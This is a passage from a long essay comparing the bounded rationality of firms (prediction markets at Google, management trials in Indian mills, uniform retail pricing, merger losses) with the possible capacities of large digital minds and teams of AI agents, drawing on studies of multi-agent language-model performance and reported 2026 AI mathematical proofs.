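Any employee at Google could trade, and the markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. Prices were too optimistic at first, so they failed Yudkowsky's first test, but the bias shrank as experienced traders bet against it. People who worked on a project, or had friends who did, made about a tenth of the trades and tended to be optimistic. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profit.

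One of Google's objectives was to hire a senior executive for a new area of work. It failed to do so for six quarters running, and staff had bet strongly against its success. An executive joked at a company-wide meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The managers then changed their plans and made the hire that quarter. Missing the same objective six times in a row is an error in a predictable direction, and the staff had predicted it long before the company acted on their forecast.

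Very few large firms run prediction markets, despite results like these. Google closed its first one in 2011, after failing to get legal permission to offer it to the public. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes building a second one in 2020. About 15,000 employees had placed a bet on it by late 2022, but he struggled to get managers to use its forecasts. Before that, he had tried to forecast safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. A vice-president there told him that the forecasts would help spread this information between divisions, but that the vice-president's own division aimed to restrict it.

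An error in the forecasts made by Google's managers of data-centre supplies could waste hundreds of millions of dollars or leave important products short of computing power. Most of the managers accepted that a market would make the forecasts more accurate, but they had little to gain from greater accuracy. Hundreds of people used the forecasts, and the company rewarded the managers for making the process transparent and easy to adjust. A market might have disrupted that process, which also helped to settle which parts of Google got scarce machines.

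Managers also like to be able to say that nobody could have foreseen a failure, and a public price of 10 cents makes that difficult. Such conflicts between managers and owners, which Jensen and Meckling described, are only part of the explanation. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) advised the lending company Upstart that a market is worth having only if its information is worth more than the time and money needed to run it. Schwarz admits that some of the questions in his market were the wrong ones. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he ran a contest on when Google would add language models to its own products, but Google's executives would have been more interested in what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do.

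### Profits that firms leave behind

A randomised trial in India provides some of the best evidence on the second test. In 2008, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues recruited 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). The firms had about 270 employees each and had been in business for 20 years on average. Many kept records they did not use. Of the plants that later received the full treatment, 93% recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

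Consultants spent a month in every plant in the experiment and recommended improvements, drawn from 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. They then stayed four more months in a randomly chosen group of plants to help put the advice into practice. These plants made better cloth, kept less yarn in stock and lost less time to broken looms. *Does Management Matter?*, the original report of the trial, puts the rise in productivity at 17% in the first year. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling.

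So an outsider could find a much better strategy for these firms than their own. The factories only had to keep their floors clean, maintain their looms and look at their own records. The study covered only 28 plants, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, and family firms in Mumbai may be easier to improve than General Motors. But these were large companies by Indian standards, and their owners stood to profit a great deal from better management.

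The research team returned in 2017. The table gives the average share of the 38 practices that the plants were using.

| | 2008 | End of the trial | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with advice and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants that had received help had lost about 40% of their gain, though they had dropped fewer practices than the consultants expected. Their output per worker was still 35% higher than the other group's, by a rougher measure than the original one. Plants tended to drop practices when they got a new manager or when the directors were busy, so the firms' improved methods still depended on the attention of a few people.

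The Indian owners may not have known what they were missing. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for American supermarkets, which have data on every sale. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow examined 73 chains of food shops, drugstores and general stores, and found that most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, in rich and poor areas alike.

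Suppose a chain pays $1 for a jar of sauce and sells it in two shops of similar size. A 1% rise in price loses 2% of sales in the first shop and 3% in the second, so the most profitable price is $2.00 in the first and $1.50 in the second. If the chain charges one price in both, the best is about $1.66, and it earns about 3% less on sauce than it would with separate prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how customers in each shop responded to prices and compared the chains' actual profits with what the best local prices would have earned. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year.

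People in the industry often explained uniform pricing by managerial inertia or a fear of seeming unfair to customers. Other economists have suggested that chains can't measure precisely enough how customers in each shop respond to prices, or that uniform prices help them avoid price wars. If customers would resent paying more than people across town, part of the $16 million is not a loss. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, also found that pricing is more uniform for some products than for others, even within food categories. Inertia is still plausible, because the chains set their *average* price at about the right level for their customers as a whole but didn't work out the right price for each shop.

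Companies make acquisitions much less often than they set the price of sauce, and put far more effort into them, but the mistakes are also larger. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz studied how share prices moved in the days around each acquisition announcement by an American company. From 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. The shareholders of the acquired companies gained, but by $134 billion less than the buyers' shareholders lost, so most of the loss was not a transfer between the two groups.

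A small number of huge deals by highly valued companies caused these losses. Without them, the buyers' shareholders would have come out ahead, and in all of the 1980s they had lost less than 2 cents per dollar spent. A buyer's share price can also fall whatever the merits of the purchase, because a company that pays with its own shares may reveal that its managers think those shares are overpriced.

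One reason buyers overpay for companies is that the bidder with the highest estimate is the most likely to win, even when no bidder is biased. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and five others make unbiased estimates of its value, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the five estimates will be about $23 million too high on average. A sensible bidder would bid less to allow for this, but overconfident bidders don't. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite work by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate that links mergers by overconfident chief executives with lower stock performance.

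### Whether competition makes up for it

A strong reply to all of this is the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that the economy as a whole can behave sensibly even if the people in it don't. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a day, all the cars still moving will be on that road. An economist could have predicted this by assuming that every driver had planned the route carefully, although none of them had.

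Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953. A firm that acts as a profit-maximiser would, whether through calculation, habit or luck, prospers and expands, while one that doesn't loses money and eventually disappears. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, and should judge the assumption by its predictions, not by whether managers think that way. If he was right, the muddle that Cyert and March found inside the firm would matter little, because competition would still favour firms that acted as if they maximised profit.

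Simon thought the predictions were a poor test of perfect rationality. The theory correctly predicts that people buy less of most things when the price rises, but shoppers who spent a fixed sum on petrol without thinking about it would also buy less when the price rose. He could find no fact about whole markets that profit maximisation could explain and bounded rationality couldn't. He thought the standard theory did badly where markets are uncertain or have few competitors. He compared using it there to applying the law for bodies falling in a vacuum to a weight sinking in molasses.

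Selection is also weaker than Friedman's conclusion requires. Alchian himself wrote that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the highest possible profit. It has to keep up with its actual rivals, and if they all make the same mistake, none of them falls behind. A supermarket chain with uniform prices, for example, mostly competes with other chains that do the same.

Even when a better firm exists, it may take a long time to win. If well-run firms have a tenth of a market and grow 5% a year faster than badly run ones, they will need 45 years to reach half of it. By then the products, the technology and the best way to run a firm will probably all have changed.

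Plants that make the same product differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't remove badly run firms quickly. Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Studies of China and India have found gaps of more than five to one. Measurement error and differences in prices and quality explain some of these gaps. But a plant that is unusually productive one year tends to be so the next, which measurement error alone wouldn't produce.

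Less productive plants do close more often, so competition weeds out some of them. In the Indian trial, however, it had not forced the badly managed firms out of business. *Does Management Matter?* attributes this partly to limits on managers' time, which kept the better firms from expanding. Nine years later, few of the new practices had spread to competing firms. All of the firms in the trial were run by families. When the researchers came back in 2017, one was closing because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over and the land was worth more for housing, not because a competitor had beaten it.

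Competition therefore still allows many mistakes that an outsider can see. It should work best on decisions that firms make often and whose results they see soon. It can do much less for a company deciding on the largest merger in its history, since neither the company nor its rivals will make such a decision many times.

### Where the limits lie

AI systems have bounded rationality just as firms do, because every physical machine has limits. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to check. A chess program examines the more promising moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are and stops when its time runs out, which is close to how Simon described human problem-solving. Yet no human can find better moves, so a system can be bounded and still pass Yudkowsky's tests relative to humans.

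A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit that resembles the limits of human attention. In *Artificial Organisations*, which an AI system drafted under human direction, Waites argues that this limit is directly analogous to bounded rationality, and that groups of AI agents therefore need organisational structure for the same reasons people do.

A developer can push back an AI's limits by adding computing power, while a firm has to work around human brains that stay the same. More computing power would help most where there is too much information for one mind, such as prices for thousands of products in thousands of shops. It would help less where nobody has collected the information or somebody is withholding it. A much more powerful mind running an Indian weaving plant would still have needed someone to write down the defects, and one at Waymo would have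 needed the vice-president's permission to see the data.

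## What a mind larger than a human brain could do

Every firm relies on human brains for its hardest thinking, and it can do little to improve them. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, contains about 86 billion neurons, and runs on about 20 watts, a third of what an old-fashioned light bulb uses. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels two million times as fast. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second.

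Working memory, which is what someone can keep in mind while thinking about something else, is even more limited. A common estimate is about four separate items. People get around this limit by writing things down or by grouping them, as when a chess master sees six pieces as one familiar formation.

People are also slow at telling each other what they think. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that all of them convey about 39 bits per second. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Speakers of languages that convey more information per syllable produce fewer syllables per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour in general produces only about 10 bits per second, although the senses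 take in around a billion. A fast typist, for example, types ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The estimate for speech is higher partly because Coupé and colleagues made less allowance for how predictable whole sentences are.

A firm can add brains, but it can't enlarge them or join them. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a single brain, whereas two colleagues have to talk. If one of them talked for eight hours without a break, the other would receive about 140 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photo.

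### What more hardware adds

A digital mind has no fixed size. Most of the advantages Genewein and colleagues list for digital systems correspond to limits of the brain.

| | Human brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Hours for a book | Several books in seconds |
| Speed of thought | Nearly fixed | Rises with faster or more numerous chips |
| Working memory | About four items | Grows with the hardware |
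| Hardware | One body for life | Can move to a better computer |
| Passing on what it has learned | Speech, writing and example | Exact copies of its memory, or of the changes that learning made to it |

Slow communication may have advantages too. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep ideas about the world and each other because they can exchange so little information. Somebody who can say only a few words has to work out which ones matter, and a machine without that limit might never learn to do this. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up the resulting ideas without having faced the limit themselves, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

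The size of an AI system is hard to compare with that of a brain. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, and the largest AI models have trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But a connection in the brain is a living structure that changes from moment to moment, and even a single neuron is complicated. When researchers trained an artificial network to imitate one neuron from the cortex, the network needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons.

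Counting operations doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, a ten-thousandfold range. The number of operations is also a poor measure of ability. According to Genewein and colleagues, better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given standard to about a third each year. At that rate, a model could take about 240 times as much computing to train as an equally good one built five years later.

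### Problems that may not fit into small minds

Arbital argues that a digital mind could solve problems that require one big brain with a lot of internal communication, whereas a firm can only hire more people, who have to put their thoughts into words to share them.

Suppose, for example, that sixteen facts are known about a mysterious disease, and the explanation becomes obvious to anyone who considers the right ones together. Each researcher can consider only one set of four. If the explanation depends on two of the facts, twenty researchers are enough to cover every pair. If it depends on three, 140 are needed, and if it depends on four, 1,820. If it depends on five, no number of researchers will find it this way, but a single mind that could consider all sixteen facts together would see it immediately.

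Real researchers can get around this limit by combining facts. If two symptoms both point to a damaged liver, "liver damage" takes up one place in memory instead of two, and one researcher can pass it on to the next. Much of science consists of finding such combinations. The example therefore applies only to problems whose parts make no sense separately, and nobody knows how common those are.

The standard historical example is general relativity, for which AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* compares Einstein with ten thousand average physicists. One reader replied that ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, could imitate a greater one. This is right in principle, since a brain is an organisation of neurons, none of which understands physics. But if each person played the part of one neuron, the organisation would need more than ten times the world's population, and its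 members would have to pass messages hundreds of times a second to keep up with the brain they were imitating.

Einstein also had more help than the example suggests. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the geometry he needed. Genewein and colleagues add that he could not have derived the theory if he had had to hunt or farm for his food. Still, the geometry was useful because Einstein could learn it and think about it together with the physics. If he had only been able to send Grossmann questions, the work might have taken much longer or never succeeded.

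### What a summary leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put a similar argument into mathematical form. They were comparing one language model that works alone with a team of them. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* the full context, meaning everything the single agent has to work with, and *M* the messages that the members of a team write from that context and pass on. Then

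*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

Anyone who has the full context could write the same summary, ignore the rest and reason exactly as the recipient would. The lowest error rate possible with the full context therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible with the summary.

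It can be much lower. Suppose a warehouse stores two chemicals in two kinds of drum. Each chemical is safe in only one kind, and all four combinations are equally likely. A report to head office that names the chemical but not the drum contains half the facts, but no information about whether the chemical is stored safely. Head office can only guess, and will be wrong half the time.

Chief executives work from summaries because no brain could hold everything their staff know. A mind with a larger working memory would need fewer summaries, so it would lose less of that knowledge.

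The inequality assumes, however, that the single agent has all the information the team has, and that agents use their information perfectly. In a firm, the driver knows the roads and the accountant knows the bills, and neither knows both unless someone passes on a summary. Language models also tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. Tran and Kiela treat this as if the agent saw a damaged copy of the context, and a good summary may preserve more than a damaged copy does.

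Another limit, at least as important for firms, is that the inequality measures information but not the work of thinking. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, but "83 × 97" is much more useful to someone without a calculator. People write textbooks because a summary can save a limited mind a great deal of work, even though it can't add information.

### One agent against a team

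Tran and Kiela then tested four language models on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. Each single agent and each team had the same limit on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, that it could use to think before answering. In a sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers with equal shares of the limit took one step each, and another agent combined their results. In a debating team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers before a third gave the final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

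| Limit (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

A limit of 100 tokens was too small for either the single agent or the teams to do any useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent had the best average, but its lead over the debaters shrank from 3 percentage points at 1,000 tokens to less than 1 at 5,000. It also used far fewer tokens than the teams.

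The teams did win in some conditions. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debaters built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47.0% right, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela encouraged the single agent to think for longer, it got 45.5%. The team may therefore have done better partly because it did more thinking under the same nominal limit, especially since Google's software made the amount of thinking hard to measure.

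The sequential team also clearly beat the single agent when 70% of the input tokens were replaced at random, though the single agent was still ahead at 30%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

The two systems also made different mistakes. Tran and Kiela tested both on 1,175 hard questions using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent answered 389 correctly and the sequential team 337, but the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. A judge who always picked the correct answer when either system gave it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. As with people's ideas, a second answer is valuable if someone can tell when it is better.

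These experiments measure what teams lose by passing messages better than they measure the benefit of a large mind. Each team consisted of copies of the model it was competing against, so no mind in the experiments was larger than any other. The questions also had short answers, and a model that could find the answer usually did so within a page or two of thinking, so a team had little to add.

### Proofs that no group of people had found

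A more direct test is whether AI can solve problems that people working together have failed to solve. Mathematics suits this test well because mathematicians outnumber the research staff of any firm and have spent decades on some problems.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. For example, a company might want to divide its staff between two offices to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best division can take impractically long, but a known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is, in general, as hard as finding the best division.

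In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He reports that she found a completely new construction in the proof and told him that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

Seven weeks later, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows of a two-by-two table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a table with twenty rows, each formula has more than two quintillion terms, but the minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant in a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because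 the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

The companies proved different versions of this. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, for a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as e raised to a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number needed could still be far higher than either bound. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

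The day after that, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large tables with *n* rows each takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so a vote among them might well have produced the wrong answer.

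As with AlphaGo's 37th move, a firm would have had trouble with ideas this strange, even if an employee had suggested them. The leaders of a mathematics institute might have refused to spend years on an approach that looked senseless to them. But several of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A strange idea then doesn't need a group's approval, and nobody has to hold the whole proof in their head. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and that the Lean version has 17.4 million lines. Someone who read one line every second, day and night, would need about 200 days to finish it.

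It is less clear whether these proofs came from one mind or many. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that an internal research model of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while Anthropic staff helped with the presentation. But one model can run as thousands of copies at once, so the proof could have come from one long train of thought or from many copies that tried different approaches and kept the one that worked. The Riemann proof also involved a human mathematician, who set the models to work.

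The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can get further than the whole human research community on some problems, but only weak evidence that this takes a single large mind. They also don't show that the AI is far ahead of the best mathematicians, for a reason Grace (2022) gives in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Suppose several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve one either, so the first AI that can has surpassed all of society while being only a little better than the best human.

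If Grace's picture is right, hiring more people who can solve problems of difficulty 9 would not have helped much, and a small improvement in the best mind mattered more than a large increase in numbers. That picture may be too simple. Mathematicians build on each other's results, and only a few specialists worked on each of these problems, so perhaps ten times as many would have succeeded.

### What might limit a larger mind

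Each increase in computing power may add less ability than the last. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the computing power reduced a language model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. Giving Tran and Kiela's single agents more time to think, by raising their limit from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, improved their scores on the test questions by less than one percentage point.

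Diminishing returns matter less if resources keep growing fast enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them rises 2.5-fold, and better methods make each calculation about three times as useful. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. At that rate, AI developers could increase their effective computing tenfold every year, and even small gains would add up, while the brains in a firm stayed the same. The estimate is uncertain, and growth in spending has to end at some point. It is also unclear how much ability an 11% reduction in error adds, because a small improvement in prediction may turn failure at a task into success.

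A very large mind would also have to wait for signals to travel between its parts. A signal takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross a brain through the fastest fibres, which is less time than a neuron usually needs before it fires again. Light in an optical fibre could cross a data centre 300 metres wide in about 1.5 millionths of a second. But a chip that completes two billion steps a second would complete 3,000 steps in that time, and real networks are slower than light. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between chips can come to take longer than the calculations themselves.

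A digital mind that filled a building would face a milder version of a problem firms have, because its parts would have to work alone for a while and then exchange results. But they would be far better connected than any group of people. A signal could travel 300 kilometres through optical fibre in the time a nerve signal takes to cross one brain, and links between neighbouring chips can carry hundreds of billions of bytes per second, compared with about five bytes per second for speech.

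Some tasks leave little room for improvement, or "headroom", as Grace calls it. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses. Forks are already about as good as they can be, and weather is so chaotic that a much better forecaster might predict it only slightly further ahead. The proof about matrix multiplication sets a similar limit, since no mind, however large, will find a general method that needs only *n*^2.2 steps.

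Many things that firms do may have little room for improvement. A chain of coffee shops already makes decent coffee, and a cleverer owner might improve its profits more than its coffee. A drug company with a larger mind might choose much better compounds to test, but a five-year trial would take just as long. In competitive work, such as advertising or lawsuits, being better than rivals always helps, though Grace points out that if both sides improve equally, the result may be much the same.

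Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious. She especially expects it where people use clumsy methods because of how their brains work. Before calculators, one could have predicted that machines would be much better at arithmetic, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads and arithmetic itself doesn't impose that limit. By the same reasoning, there may be headroom wherever a firm has to break up a problem only because no employee can hold all of it in their head.

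### Whether human power comes from individual minds

Grace also doubts that individual intelligence is what makes humans powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries that other people made, shared and saved, and from living among millions of people who can coordinate. Grace writes that human brains on their own achieve very little, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

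If so, a mind twice as good as any human one would add more to the shared stock of technology than any one person does, but that addition could still be tiny and would not make its technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to do what a whole society does.

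This is a good argument against expecting one slightly superhuman system to outdo a large firm at everything. It is weaker for a system that has read most of what people have written, because that system starts with much of Bob's inheritance. Grace herself thinks AI will probably be better than people at drawing on it. But some of the inheritance isn't written down. A factory owner benefits from knowledge built into the factory's machines and its workers' habits, and an AI that has only read about factories may lack that knowledge.

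Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The group imagines a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could derive general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

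They may be right, but no human had managed it before those concepts existed either, and Einstein inherited all of them. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence that AI can invent things that are new to experts in a field, but not that it could have invented calculus, because the proof starts from ideas mathematicians already had. In physics, a new concept also has to agree with experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make those run faster.

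The argument from culture also applies to firms, because a firm is partly a means of storing what people have learned and passing it on to their successors. But employees can read only so much and can tell each other only a few dozen bits per second, so no one employee learns most of the knowledge held in a large firm. A system that could take in the entire archive might find connections that the firm's employees had missed for years. How much power it gained from them would depend partly on other people. Grace notes that even a brilliant AI could be at a disadvantage if it had no right to own property or sign contracts and the money from its work went to its owners.

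## Organisations made of AI copies

A firm that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find one or spend years training one. If the engineer is an AI system, the firm only needs enough computing power to run another copy. The copy starts with everything the original has learned, and the firm can switch it off after the job and start it again months later.

Copying also can make expensive training worthwhile. Suppose that turning an AI into an outstanding tax lawyer costs $100 million. That is $10 million per lawyer if a firm runs ten copies, which is far too much, but only $1,000 per lawyer if it runs 100,000, which is much less than law school costs.

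### The fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI systems as capable as people do every job. He is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly as he describes. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself and has to rely on reports that other people have filtered. An automated Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai. The copies would review every change to the code and handle every negotiation with the same plan in mind.

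A central version, which Patel calls mega-Sundar, would learn from everything the copies had seen. He thinks it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions. The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied.

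Genewein and colleagues expect that organisations of AI copies could also have fewer layers of management. Human organisations need many layers because the people at the top can take in so little, whereas an AI chief executive could, almost literally, "talk" to every employee. If each of 10,000 workers writes 2,000 words a day, someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can keep up with sixty of them. A model that reads 10,000 words a second would finish all twenty million words in about 33 minutes. Removing layers would be a large gain in Williamson's model, where each layer of managers loses a tenth of the message.

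Even if the central AI can read all twenty million words, they may not fit into its working memory, and it would then have to work from notes that leave things out. The workers have the same problem when they communicate with each other. One copy can send another its full working state, including every file and half-finished argument, but the recipient needs room for it. *s$^3$* (2026), which trained teams of small language models, shows how fast the number of messages grows with team size. If each of *N* agents sends one message to all the others, the team has to deliver *N*(*N* − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 240 for sixteen. Each agent receives *N* − 1 of them, and they take up space it could have used for its own reasoning.

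Copying solves the problem of hiring, but it is unclear whether it also solves the problem of working together. In the model by Imas, Koh and Legg, a giant firm of copies takes over only if the copies coordinate better than any human can. Researchers have begun to measure how well copies coordinate.

### Where teams of agents gain and lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked on separate parts of a task and never communicated. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both. The study tested 180 combinations of model, team and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every combination had the same instructions, tools and total token budget, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use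 alone.

| Task | Type of team | Score compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | With a coordinator | 80.9% higher |
| Finding information on the web | Talking directly to each other | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | All four types | 39% to 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.9% would raise a score of 30 to about 54, and a loss of 70% would reduce it to 9.

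Kim and Liu (2026) explain the difference in a blog post with the same title. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with its rivals. But in the planning task, every step depends on the ones before it. A team uses part of its budget on messages, which leaves no member with enough to think the plan through. Teams also did worse on tasks that needed many software tools, for a similar reason.

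Kim and colleagues also measured how readily one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. Compared with a single agent, teams whose members never communicated amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because if a single agent fails on more than about 6% of its tasks, no team can fail 17 times as often. Comparing the two figures is more informative, since it shows that a coordinator that reviewed the work before using it cut the spread of errors by about three quarters, though not to the level of a single agent.

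Adding agents stopped helping, or did harm, once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a simple model that suggests one reason. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, that share changes by

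*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*,

which is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A team in which 60% of the agents are right improves to 66% after one round, but a team that starts at 85% falls to 81%, because it has more right answers to lose.

A better model may also be harder to talk out of a right answer, which would raise the threshold. The 45% figure therefore applies to the models and tasks of 2025, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same.

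In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of teams of AI agents into 14 types. According to Imas and colleagues, the teams failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over, or didn't check the results properly. These teams ran on older models such as GPT-4o, from 2024, and the failure rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better. But large companies have the same problems, and making perfect copies of an agent doesn't stop the copies from working at cross purposes or failing to check results.

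### More agents or more thinking

Many experiments make teams look better than they are by comparing a team with a single agent that answers once, although the team uses several times as much computing power. With the same computing power, the single agent could answer several times and take the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies that compared teams of AI agents with single agents. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single agent's one quick answer and the studies also allowed a fairer comparison. The team's lead disappeared in 53 of these when the single agent could answer repeatedly. On average, teams were about 4 percentage points behind single agents that answered repeatedly or had a matched budget.

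One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how debate can seem to help if it is compared only with a single agent's answer. Across 14 combinations of a model and a test, accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for five agents that debated the question, and 74.7% for a simple vote among the five agents' first answers. Debate took more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, with one open-weight model (a model anyone can download), debate also failed to beat voting when both used the same amount of computing. This is unsurprising when every agent has read the same text, because their messages can't add information to it. He therefore also gave each agent a different part of the evidence, a setup in which talking should help most. The agents now had useful information to share, but they failed to use it and scored lower than random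 guessing among the four possible answers.

Voting works only when answers are short enough to match. If ten agents each write a large program, they will produce ten different programs, so none will have a majority. A firm with a big job has to divide it up or wait for one agent to do everything.

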